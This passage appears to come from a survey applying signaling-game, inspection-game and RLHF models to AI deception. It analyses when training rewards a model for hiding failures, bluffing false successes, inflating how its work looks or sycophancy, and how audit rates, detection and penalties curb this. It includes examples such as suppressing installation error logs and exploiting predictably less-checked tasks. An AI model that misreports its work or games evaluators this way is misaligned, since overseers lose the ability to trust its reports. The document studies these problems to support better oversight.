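Kane and Zollman estimated how often replicator dynamics lead to full honesty. They drew 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which full honesty was an equilibrium, with every parameter between 0 and 1, and ran each version from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, the honest equilibrium had an extremely small basin of attraction. The basin tended to be larger when the signal cost was lower. In a second set of 1,000 games, where the signal cost was too low for full honesty, populations reached the hybrid equilibrium significantly more often than populations in the first set had reached full honesty.

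Because those were different games, the researchers also let children choose between a more costly signal that could support full honesty and a less costly one that could support only the hybrid equilibrium. The hybrid equilibrium had the larger basin in the vast majority of 1,000 such games. Honesty did better only when the more costly signal cost very little and the other cost almost nothing. Wagner found the same ranking in the education game at every signal cost in the study, although many populations ended with no communication.

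These results depend on drawing parameters and starting populations evenly from the whole possible range. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) shows how much that choice matters. It uses a game by the biologist Magnus Enquist in which two animals compete for a resource. Each animal is weak or strong and sends one of two free signals, then decides whether to flee, attack at once, or attack only if the other stays. A weak animal can bluff by sending the signal strong animals use, but a strong opponent may attack before the bluffer can flee.

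In earlier simulations of this game, one group found stable mixtures of honest and bluffing animals, while another found none. Számadó reran the game with all 36 distinct strategies available, using 3,000 sets of parameters from the first group's work. When populations started as a random mixture of all 36, most ended with no signaling. When they started with only eight strategies, including honest and bluffing ones, fully honest populations and mixed ones were both common, and the parameters largely determined which evolved. With the second group's parameters, populations usually ended with no signaling, whichever strategies they started with.

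Számadó argues that the narrower start is more realistic, because animal signals usually develop from cues that already carry information. This is plausible, but the 3,000 sets of parameters came from regions where signaling had evolved before, so the results don't show how common signaling is in general. Approval training probably resembles the narrower start, because a language model begins with patterns from human text and raters begin with some trust in what they read. This starting point makes a complete loss of communication less likely than random starts suggest, but it does not favor full honesty over a mixture.

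### From populations to model training

Replicator dynamics describe populations, but the same equation describes an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. The model gives answer i with probability p_i and then receives reward r_i, and its average reward is r̄. Suppose the model has an adjustable score s_i for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way:

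p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Policy gradient methods, which are common in approval training, adjust scores in the direction that raises the average reward. The ordinary policy gradient changes each score at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), so the score of a rare answer barely moves. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. This removes the factor p_i, and each score changes at the rate r_i − r̄. The probabilities then change at the rate

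dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares and rewards in place of fitness. In the coding example, broken code receives 0.2 more reward on average than an admission of failure, so its probability would rise from 10% to 50% in about 11 units of training time. The ordinary gradient moves in the same direction but raises the probability of a rare bluff more slowly. With the same step size, the probability of broken code grows about 50 times more slowly than under the natural gradient when it is at 1%, and half as fast when it is at 50%.

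*Maynard Smith revisited* (2025) cites several proofs that replicator dynamics can emerge from reinforcement learning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also trained pairs of reinforcement learning agents to play the Sir Philip Sidney game. Across three sets of payoffs, the agent playing the child learned never to signal in 46% to 83% of runs, more often than it learned any other strategy. But in each run the child was either always needy or always healthy, so the parent could learn the best response without a signal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about cases where the receiver needs information from the signal.

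Real training differs from the single-prompt equation in several ways. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding broken code on one task can change its answers on others. Training can also reward only answers that the model produces, so a bluff that never appears cannot spread. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop a bluff from replacing all other answers, because the penalty grows as those answers become rarer.

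What matters most is whether the receiver adapts. Suppose parents in the earlier example answered a fixed share of signals, whatever the children did. If they answered 20%, no healthy child would gain by bluffing, and if they answered 30%, every healthy child would. A reward model with fixed parameters is also a receiver that doesn't adapt, so training against it pushes the answer to a given prompt toward whichever option gets the higher reward. A cycle or a hybrid equilibrium can arise only if the receiver adapts, for example because raters become more suspicious and developers retrain the reward model on the raters' new judgments.

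Even when the parents receiving signals adapt, the share of signals they answer approaches zero as the signal cost approaches zero. Partial honesty in approval training therefore needs a deterrent, such as a rater's checks, just as full honesty does.

### Evolutionary models of AI systems

A few researchers have applied these dynamics to AI. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) models RLHF as a contest between two models, each of which gives either an aligned or a misaligned answer. If only one answer is aligned, the judge picks it except when making an error, say 10% of the time. If both are aligned or both are misaligned, a neutral judge picks each one half the time. An aligned answer therefore does better whatever the other model does, winning 50% of contests instead of 10% against an aligned answer, and 90% instead of 50% against a misaligned one. Mattsson uses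 replicator dynamics because they resemble the short-sighted steps of gradient descent, and under them both models become aligned.

A biased judge can change this. Suppose the judge likes one model's style so much that the other model wins only 5% of contests when both are aligned. The disfavored model then does better by being misaligned, because it wins 10% of contests through the judge's errors. Mattsson concludes that this model becomes misaligned while the favored one stays aligned.

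The payoffs support that conclusion only if the disfavored model wins more than 10% of contests when both are misaligned. In the case Mattsson describes, this figure is also below the error rate. If it is 5%, the favored model raises its share of wins from 90% to 95% by becoming misaligned too. The disfavored model then gains by returning to alignment, and the two keep cycling.

The model assumes that the judge can recognize alignment and usually rewards it. The effect of a bias on the outcome is derived from these assumptions. Because the judge has no hidden facts to infer, the result is about favoritism rather than deception. In standard RLHF, both answers usually come from the same language model, so a lasting bias would have to favor a style of answer.

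Deceiver's Game X does include deception. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) studies a version in which agents interact through networks. Each agent is a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator. Investigators are honest and check what others tell them, but checking subtracts from their payoff. Payoffs measure advantage over the other player, so one player's gain is the other's loss. With the main settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, and an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver. A truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator, because the unnecessary check lowers the investigator's payoff.

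Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock–paper–scissors. If everyone interacts with everyone, the payoffs balance at 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators, but simulated populations keep cycling. These results depend on the assumed payoffs. Deception would take over if its payoff penalty were small enough for deceivers to beat investigators as well, and truth-telling would win if the penalty exceeded the gain from deceiving.

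Song and colleagues also simulated populations in which some of the 900 agents kept one strategy permanently. On a square grid, deceivers gained most when 13% of agents always told the truth without checking. They rose to about 85% of the remaining agents, because they had a steady supply of victims. Truth-tellers gained most when 29% of agents always investigated, rising to about 66% of the rest. The model assumes that investigators never make mistakes, so real investigators could help less.

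In the simulations, an "exposure penalty" also did not stabilize truth-telling. This is not evidence that punishing exposed deception fails, because in the payoff formula with these settings, raising the penalty parameter from 0 to 0.4 reduces a deceiver's loss to an investigator from 0.15 to 0.09.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. A system's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors. In the theory's analysis of deception, fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving evaluators. Successors inherit these two contributions independently, and total fitness has an upper limit. Every system also has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy of itself that will only ever make more copies, which keeps later redesigns from losing what earlier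 ones achieved.

Harris proves from these assumptions that average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of successors can reach. If capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 2, total fitness can be close to 7 only if both are close to their limits, so selection increases both. Without the assumption about copies, average fitness might not rise.

The theory thus assumes that deception increases fitness and derives how much of it selection will produce. It leaves out the chance of detection and any tradeoff between deception and capability, either of which could make the amount of deception that maximizes fitness small or zero. It also leaves out the possibility that evaluators become more careful as deception spreads, as the parents do in the Sir Philip Sidney game. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove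 the advantage of deceiving human evaluators but not the advantage of exploiting flaws in the tests.

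## How the cost of checking sets the amount of deception

An evaluator can limit bluffing by checking more carefully as it spreads, but every check takes time or money. A small game with invented numbers illustrates how much bluffing remains at a given cost per check, and how much the evaluator gains by fixing the rate of checking in advance.

### The checking game

As in the coding example, a model that fails a task can either admit the failure or hand in a false answer and claim success. The rater checks a share q of the claimed successes, and a check exposes a false answer with probability d. The rater approves every claim it does not expose as false. The model's reward is 1 for approval, h for admitting failure, and −f for an exposed false answer.

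A false answer earns 1 − qd(1 + f) on average. With these rewards, the earlier threshold G / (G + L) means that it pays better than an admission when

qd < (1 − h) / (1 + f)

If h is 0.2 and f is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.5. With checks that expose 80% of false answers, the rater has to check at least 62.5% of claimed successes to remove the advantage of bluffing. With checks that expose only 40%, no audit rate is high enough, because even if the rater checks every claimed success, a false answer earns 0.36 on average, against 0.2 for an admission. The developer would have to improve the checks, raise the penalty to at least 1, or raise the reward for an admission to at least 0.36.

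### A rater who decides case by case

Suppose each check costs the rater k, and approving a false answer costs it L = 10. (L no longer stands for the model's loss from exposure.) The model solves 60% of its tasks, and d is 0.8. The rater does not commit in advance to checking, so it checks a claim only when that check seems worth its cost.

Let x be the share of claimed successes that are false. A check saves the rater dxL on average. As in the hybrid equilibrium of the Sir Philip Sidney game, bluffing settles at the level that leaves the receiver indifferent. Here that means a check saves exactly what it costs, so

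x = k / (dL)

At k = 1, one claim in eight is false. Out of 100 tasks, the model gives 60 correct answers and falsely claims success on about 8.6 others, so it disguises 21% of its 40 failures. At k = 2, a quarter of the claims are false and the model disguises half of its failures. From k = 3.2 upward it disguises all of them, because a check is no longer worth more than its cost even when every failure is reported as a success.

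The rater's decision depends only on the ratio k/d, the cost of a check divided by the probability that it exposes a false answer. Yang (2023), in *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, calls this ratio the quality-adjusted verification cost. A check that costs 1 and exposes 80% of false answers is equivalent to a check that costs 1.25 and exposes all of them.

The penalty f does not appear in the formula for x, just as the signal cost did not affect the share of healthy children that bluff. A larger penalty only reduces the number of checks needed to keep the model indifferent. If the developer raises the penalty from 0.6 to 3, the audit rate falls from 62.5% to 25%, but the model still disguises 21% of its failures at k = 1. A higher reward for admissions has the same effect. Either change affects the amount of deception only when it makes deterrence possible. If checks expose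 40% of false answers, for example, the model disguises every failure at k = 1 when the penalty is 0.6, but only half of them when the penalty is 3.

In this game, a model that succeeds more often disguises a larger share of its failures. At k = 1, a model that solves 80% of tasks instead of 60% disguises 57% of its failures. A model that solves 90% disguises all of them, because at most one in ten of its claims can be false, and a check is justified only if at least one in eight is. The rater also receives more false answers from the two better models, 11.4 per 100 tasks at 80% success and 10 at 90%, compared with 8.6 at 60%.

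### Fixing the audit rate in advance

A developer could instead commit to checking 62.5% of claimed successes, or slightly more, whatever the checks find. The model then does best to admit every failure. Out of 100 tasks, it claims 60 successes and the developer checks 37.5 of them, so checking costs 0.375k per task. Without any checks, the model would disguise all its failures, and the developer would lose 10 on each of the 40% of tasks that fail, or an average of 4 per task. The developer therefore loses less by committing to these checks than by not checking at all, as long as k is below about 10.7.

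| Cost of a check (k) | Failures disguised without commitment | Loss per task without commitment | Loss per task with committed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 3.2 | 100% | 4.00 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 100% | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 100% | 4.00 | 4.50 |

When the cost of a check, k, is between 3.2 and 10.7, a rater who decides case by case never checks, although a developer who committed to checking in advance would gain by checking most claims. That commitment is hard to keep because a successful audit program finds no deception. Every check confirms an honest answer and so looks like a waste, but if the developer stops checking for that reason, bluffing is rewarded again.

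An audit rate a little below the threshold is worse than no auditing when checks cost more than 3.2. At k = 5, a developer who checks 60% of claims deters no bluffs and loses about 5.1 per task, including the cost of the checks. Checking 62.5%, the threshold, would reduce the loss to 1.9. A real developer would also want some margin above the threshold, because a model learns slowly from small differences in reward. At an audit rate of 65%, an admission earns only 0.032 more than a bluff. Under the replicator equation, bluffing would take 15 times as long to decline as it would if the developer checked every claim.

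Training makes it easier, in one respect, to commit to an audit rate. A developer can write the rate into the program that assigns rewards. The rate can then influence the model without a credible announcement, because it affects how often false answers lose reward. A rater who chooses which answers in a queue to examine is closer to the case without commitment.

The classic economic model of auditing, from *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), also fixes the rules beforehand. A firm knows the return on a project, but an investor can learn it only through a costly audit. Their contract sets the payments and when an audit will take place. If a given return must either always or never be audited, the best contract resembles a loan. The firm makes a fixed payment when returns are high and is audited, as in bankruptcy, when they are low.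 Audits fall on reports of low returns because the firm gains by understating what it can pay. In approval training, a model gains by overstating its success, so audits should fall on claims of success.

Townsend also showed that auditing at random can cost less than auditing every time, because audits can be less frequent when the penalty is more than enough to deter lying. If the firm's possible loss has no limit, the audit rate can come arbitrarily close to zero. With the numbers in the checking game, the necessary rate is 1/(1 + f), where f is the penalty, so a penalty of 9 permits a rate of 10% and a penalty of 99 permits 1%.

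A model that learns only from its own rewards may not respond to such rare penalties the way Townsend's firm would. At a 1% audit rate, the rater exposes one bluff in 125. In a training batch with 50 bluffs, there is a 67% chance that the rater exposes none of them, in which case bluffing appears to earn 1 every time. The penalty still cancels the gain on average, but training would be very noisy, and the model might bluff often for a long time before the penalties offset the gains.

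### What the game assumes

This game assumes that the model can detect when it has failed. If the model also makes mistakes it cannot detect, those mistakes replace bluffs in the rater's calculation. With five sincere errors in every 100 tasks and k = 1, the balance still requires about 8.6 false claims, so only 3.6 are bluffs. The game also assumes that the rater knows what share of claims is false. An overly trusting rater would check too little, and bluffing would exceed k/(dL) until the rater noticed.

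The analysis assumes that all false answers do equal harm and are equally hard to expose. It also assumes that the rater prefers approving an unchecked claim to rejecting it. When the model disguises every failure, this holds only if rejecting a correct answer lowers the rater's payoff by at least 6.7. The last assumption is that the model cannot predict which claims the rater will check. Suppose the rater checks every claim on half of the tasks and a quarter of the claims on the other half, for an average of 62.5%. If the model can tell the halves apart, a bluff on the less-checked half earns 0.68, more than three times the reward for admitting failure.

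Public transport has the same problem. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyzes ticket checks in Munich as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources verifies whether someone else follows the rules. In equilibrium, fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before the inspectors reached them.

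In the ticket game, a larger penalty does reduce cheating, because the transport company keeps the fine, and a higher fine makes checks worthwhile even when fewer people cheat. At equilibrium, the share of passengers without a ticket is the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, and the share of passengers that inspectors check is the fare divided by the fine. If a check costs 1.5, the fare is 3 and the fine is 60, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel without paying. Doubling the fine halves both figures. In the checking game, the penalty lowers the model's reward but gives the rater nothing. A bonus for the rater would work more like a fine. If the rater received 6 for each false answer it exposed, the share of disguised failures at k = 1 would fall from 21% to 13%.

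### False alarms

Suppose a check also wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, and each wrong rejection gives the model the usual penalty and costs the rater 8. Bluffing still stops being worthwhile for the model at an audit rate of 62.5%, because the rater does not check admissions. But the average reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.9, and the cost of committed audits rises by 0.3 per task. Deterrence is now worthwhile only up to k = 9.9.

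False alarms do more damage when the rater decides case by case. The benefit of a check must then be at least k plus the expected loss from rejecting good work, so checking is worthwhile only if bluffs are more common. At k = 1, the share of disguised failures rises from 21% to 39%. Even at k = 0, it is 15%.

Avenhaus found the same effect in a model of arms control. An inspector who can choose whether to inspect has no reason to examine a state that always obeys the treaty, because inspecting could only produce a false alarm. Full compliance therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and some violations remain. Compliance returns if the inspector credibly announces a procedure and always carries it out. The inspector then chooses the lowest false-alarm rate that still catches enough violations to deter them. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this arrangement leadership in *Inspection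 games*.

Developers often have to choose between a sensitive check and one that rarely raises false alarms. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, studied a detector that examines every message at no cost. They found that detectors with a high rate of true alarms encourage more honesty than detectors with a low rate of false ones. The same is true in the checking game when the developer has committed to an audit rate, because only the detection probability then affects whether a bluff is worthwhile. The result reverses when the rater decides case by case whether to check. In that case, starting from 39% disguised failures, raising the detection probability from 80% to 90% reduces the share to 34%, while eliminating the 10% false-alarm rate reduces it to 21%.

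### When a liar risks only disbelief

In the checking game, the model's payoff is 0.8 lower when its deception is exposed than when it makes an admission. Most economic models of lie detection include no such penalty. In those models, a receiver who detects a lie only updates their belief and acts on it, so only that reaction can deter lying.

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, proved that when sender and receiver want nearly the same thing, full honesty can be an equilibrium even if the receiver detects fewer than half of all lies. In the earlier cheap-talk example, the sender wants a rating 0.1 above the true quality. Suppose the rater responds to a detected lie with a rating of 1 if the claim was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Most liars would dislike that rating, and no sender gains by lying as long as the detection probability is between about 5% and 95%.

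Better detection can make full honesty impossible. If the rater detects lies with 97% probability, a sender of quality 0.9 that wants a rating of 1 could claim 0.49, expecting the rater to detect the lie and respond with a 1. Balbuzanov found that if senders must make precise claims, full honesty is possible only in an intermediate range of detection probabilities and when detection is certain. If senders can also make vague claims, full honesty is possible whenever the detection probability is high enough.

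A model trained on approval always gains from a higher rating, so only a low rating can punish it. But a model with the lowest quality already gets the lowest rating by telling the truth, so it loses nothing if a lie is detected. Full honesty therefore requires a further penalty unless detection is certain.

Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas studied such a sender in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), where the receiver detects each lie with a fixed probability. In their equilibrium, low-quality senders claim to be among the best, while everyone else is honest. Senders of middling quality don't exaggerate because a detected lie would make them look like the worst. If quality is evenly spread from 0 to 1, the sender's payoff equals the receiver's rating of it, and the receiver detects half of all lies, then senders below 0.4 falsely claim a quality above 0.6. The receiver believes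 claims between 0.4 and 0.6, and rates senders who claim more at 0.6 unless it detects a lie. Raising the detection probability to 80% reduces the share of senders that lie from 40% to 25%.

### When the receiver chooses whether to check

*Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) replaces the fixed detection probability with a costly check that the receiver can choose to make. As in the checking game without commitment, some lying must remain, because the receiver would never check if no one lied. In one example, a check costs about 0.087. Senders with a quality below 0.25 falsely claim at least 0.5, and those above 0.5 make the same claim truthfully. Senders between 0.25 and 0.5 truthfully report that range, and the receiver never checks them. If the sender's payoff equals its rating, the receiver checks 40% of the claims of at least 0.5.

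The receiver's average loss in this example, including the cost of checks, falls from 0.083 without communication to 0.078. The whole gain comes from the senders in the middle, which stay honest because a detected lie would place them among the worst. Exposing liars adds no net gain, because the information from each check is worth exactly what the check costs. Sadakane and Tam proved that the whole gain also comes from deterrence in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

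They also compared this check, which reveals only whether a claim is true, with one that costs the same and reveals the sender's actual quality. The receiver does better with the less informative check. When a check reveals actual quality, a caught liar gets the same rating an honest report would have earned, so exaggerating carries no risk. The same happens in approval training when an exposed bluff gets the same reward as an admission.

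The cost of a check can vary between cases, and the sender may not know it. *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) analyzes this situation. As the highest possible cost approaches zero, the receiver checks almost every claim, but the lowest sender types still lie because being caught leaves them no worse off than telling the truth. In the checking game, where senders are penalized if caught, bluffing falls toward zero as the checking cost k does.

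The receiver checks only when the cost turns out to be low, so the information from checks is worth more on average than it costs, unlike in Sadakane and Tam's model. Variation in the cost also changes the effect of penalties in the checking game. Suppose the checking cost k is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that the average is still 1. To check 62.5% of claims, the rater must be willing to check at costs up to 1.25, which requires the model to disguise 28% of its failures. If the developer raises the penalty to 3, the rater needs to check only the quarter of claims with the lowest costs, up to 0.5, and the share of disguised failures falls to 10%. The earlier result, in which a larger penalty left deception unchanged, therefore depends on every check costing the same.

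### When better detection leads to more lying

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Dziuda and Salas about how senders respond to better detection. In its model, the sender commits to a policy, such as lying about half of its failures, and the receiver knows the policy. The sender faces no further consequence when a lie is detected.

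Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model that bluff at different rates, lets raters become familiar with each version, and keeps the one that gets the most approval. Every version solves a third of its tasks, and the raters approve an answer if they are at least 50% confident in it. An honest version gets approval on a third of tasks. A version that disguises half of its failures claims success on two thirds of tasks, and the raters approve all of those claims because half are true. A version that bluffs more often gets no approval, because the raters' confidence in its claims falls below 50%.

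Now suppose the raters detect a quarter of false claims. A claim that survives has become more credible, which leaves room for more bluffing. The winning version disguises two thirds of its failures, and the raters still approve false answers on half of them. If the raters detect half of all false claims, the winning version disguises every failure, with the same result. In general, if a share μ of tasks succeeds and raters require confidence t, which is higher than μ, detection does not benefit them until its probability exceeds

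1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ))

which is 50% in this example. Above that level better detection does help the raters, although the sender's best policy becomes peculiar and includes reporting some successes as failures. With false alarms, weak detection makes the sender worse off but still does not help the receiver. Min and Ederer also show that detection becomes useless at any strength if the sender can make a statement too vague to count as a lie, such as "the program may or may not work".

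The result depends on the sender's ability to keep to its policy. Min and Ederer also analyze a sender whose commitment holds only some of the time. If it holds one time in three, the receiver in this example benefits from better detection until the probability of detection reaches 25%, and then again only after it passes 50%.

A receiver that can choose whether to check also limits the sender. In an example by Yang, a shopping platform commits to a rule for recommending products, whose quality is evenly spread from 0 to 1. Each product costs 0.6, and customers want only those with quality above 0.6. If customers cannot check, the platform recommends everything above 0.2, because the average quality of those products is just high enough for customers to buy. An automatic check that worked 90% of the time would not change this rule. But if customers can choose to pay 0.01 for such a check,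 the platform raises its cutoff to 0.34, because it gains by making some recommendations reliable enough that customers buy without checking.

The table compares the models by the features that account for most of their disagreements.

| Model | Who commits | What determines checks | Penalty beyond disbelief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking game, case by case | Nobody | The rater's choice | Yes | The cost of checking sets the amount of bluffing |
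| Checking game, fixed audits | Developer | A rate fixed in advance | Yes | No bluffing above the threshold |
| Townsend | Both sides | A contract | Yes | Honest reports |
| Balbuzanov | Nobody | A fixed probability | No | Full honesty is possible if interests are close |
| Dziuda and Salas | Nobody | A fixed probability | No | Better detection reduces lying |
| Sadakane and Tam | Nobody | The receiver's choice, at a known cost | No | Some lying remains, and deterrence provides the benefit |
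| Shaver | Nobody | The receiver's choice, at a private cost | No | The lowest senders lie even when checks are almost free |
| Min and Ederer | Sender | A fixed probability | No | More lying cancels out weak detection |

Ordinary approval training does not produce a committed sender, because it rewards each answer separately, and a bluff that slightly reduces trust in later answers still gets its full reward. Selection among finished models is different because each version's overall approval also reflects its reputation, as the example of the competing versions shows. A developer who penalizes exposed bluffs during training but chooses the final model by its approval rate could therefore bring back some of the bluffing that the penalties removed.

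## Mathematical models of training on human approval

The checking game compares the reward for a bluff with the reward for an admission, but it leaves out how human judgments become a reward and how the reward changes the model. Several papers model these steps and show when approval training selects a worse model, and how far it moves a model toward misleading answers.

### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

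*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an agent that observes everything that happens during a task and an evaluator who sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. When the evaluator compares two pieces of work, these expected values are the scores in the preference formula given earlier.

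Ordinary RLHF treats the judgments as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns how good the work looks instead of how good it is. Let J be the average true value of the work a policy (a rule for choosing actions) produces, and let J_obs be the average apparent value of that work. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF then maximizes J_obs, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

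A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its work looks better than it is, counting zero whenever the work looks worse. Its underestimation error is the reverse. Two definitions compare a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true value. It gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

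Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem is that a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse.

### The software-installation example

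In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failed attempt out of the log. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

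If the log does not mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −4 − r. Let s be the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth 1 − s(5 + r), while a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding failures gets the higher reward when

s < 5 / (5 + r)

This is the detection threshold G / (G + L) with G = 5, L = r and suspicion in place of detection. If r is 1, the evaluator must be at least 83% sure of a hidden failure to remove the advantage of hiding it. The table shows the case where half of all attempts succeed, r is 1 and suspicion is 50%.

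| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any failure | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides failures, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with an artificial evaluator, where the learned policy switched to honest logging at the suspicion level the formula predicts.

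Suspicion, unlike a check, subtracts nothing from the evaluator's payoff, but the evaluator will also suspect agents that had good reason to stop. In a second example of this problem, an agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library worth another 5. Half of all attempts fail, and a failure subtracts 1. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can ask for a detailed log that proves success, but reading it subtracts 1 from the evaluator's payoff.

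The best policy is to try the installation with default logging, which is worth 3 on average. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, RLHF selects detailed logging, which is worth 2.5, an example of overjustification. If the evaluator thinks the chance is 90%, RLHF selects stopping after Python, because the silent log makes the work look worth 5.5 when it is worth 1. RLHF's choice changes from one to the other at 30%, and it does not select the best policy at any probability.

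### How a worse policy wins

The theorem rests on an identity. For any policy, the apparent value minus the true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Call this difference the policy's net evaluation error. A worse policy gets more reward than a better one only if

difference in net evaluation error > loss of true value

In the CUDA example, hiding failures has 0.5 less true value than honest logging, but its net error is 1.5 while honest logging's is zero, so hiding scores 1 higher. The theorem follows because a higher net error requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

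Both occur if only one CUDA attempt in ten succeeds. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 but looks worth −2. Trying to install CUDA and hiding failures is worth −3.4 but looks worth −0.7. This second policy is 4.4 worse, but the net errors favor it by 5.7, so RLHF selects it.

The identity also implies that if no policy's net error exceeds 0.1 in either direction, the policy that RLHF selects is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. An evaluator therefore does not need to see everything, as long as the missing information has little effect on the value of the work.

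### How far training moves toward the misleading answer

These results identify the policy that gets the most reward, but developers usually penalize training for departing from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact optimum under the usual penalty. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a choice between a misleading answer and an honest one, this means

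final odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap/β)

Suppose the starting model gives the misleading answer 1% of the time, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. If the reward for that answer is 0.5 higher and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The misleading answer then appears about 60% of the time. The table gives its final share for other values, starting from the same 1%.

| Reward gap | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
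|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 60% | 99.6% |

In the coding example from the first section, the gap is 0.5 if the rater catches 30% of broken programs and 0.2 if the rater catches 60%. With β at 0.1, raising detection from 30% to 60% lowers the final share of broken code from 60% to 6.9%, even though broken code still gets a higher reward than an admission. At 80% detection the gap is zero and the share stays at 1%. Better checking therefore helps well before it reaches the 80% threshold, as long as the penalty for departing from the starting model is strong enough.

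Real models can mislead in many ways that earn different rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) extends the calculation to whole classes of answers. It replaces e^(reward gap/β) with a comparison of two averages of e^(reward/β), one over sycophantic answers, which agree with a user's false belief, and one over answers that correct it. Each average depends heavily on the highest rewards in its class.

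Suppose every honest answer earns a reward of 0.5, while nine in ten misleading answers earn 0.3 and the tenth earns 1. Misleading answers then earn 0.37 on average, less than honest ones. With a strong penalty, β = 1, the share of misleading answers falls slightly, from 1% to 0.9%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 13%, and nearly all of these are the rare answers that earn 1. A developer who compared only average rewards would expect training to reduce misleading answers in both cases.

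The formula gives the result of training a sufficiently flexible model to completion. Penalties are often so weak that training stops long before reaching that result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a β of 0.0001, at which a gap of 0.001 would eventually raise the probability of a misleading answer from 1% to 99.6%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty produced no more true reward than stopping training at the same distance from the starting model. The length of training can therefore matter as much as β in practice.

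### Retraining the reward model

A reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Developers therefore often collect judgments on the new answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the language model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model's policy is the leader, because its answers become the reward model's training data. The reward model is the follower, and it responds by fitting the judgments of those answers as well as it can.

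Changing the policy affects its reward in two ways. It changes the score of the answers under the current reward model, and it changes the data that will shape the next reward model. With θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's, the full effect is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ/dθ)

where J now stands for the policy's average score, less the penalty for departing from the starting model. Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ. Gauthier and colleagues call the omitted part the parameter-steering term.

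Without that term, the policy moves toward answers that the reward model currently overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy may have moved to other overrated answers. A reward model too simple to represent what people want may also be unable to fix one error without creating another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model lacked capacity.

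Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an estimate of the missing term to each answer's reward. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they approximate it by how much training on an answer would change that answer's own score. In the simplest version, the correction is

−γ × (score − true value) × sensitivity

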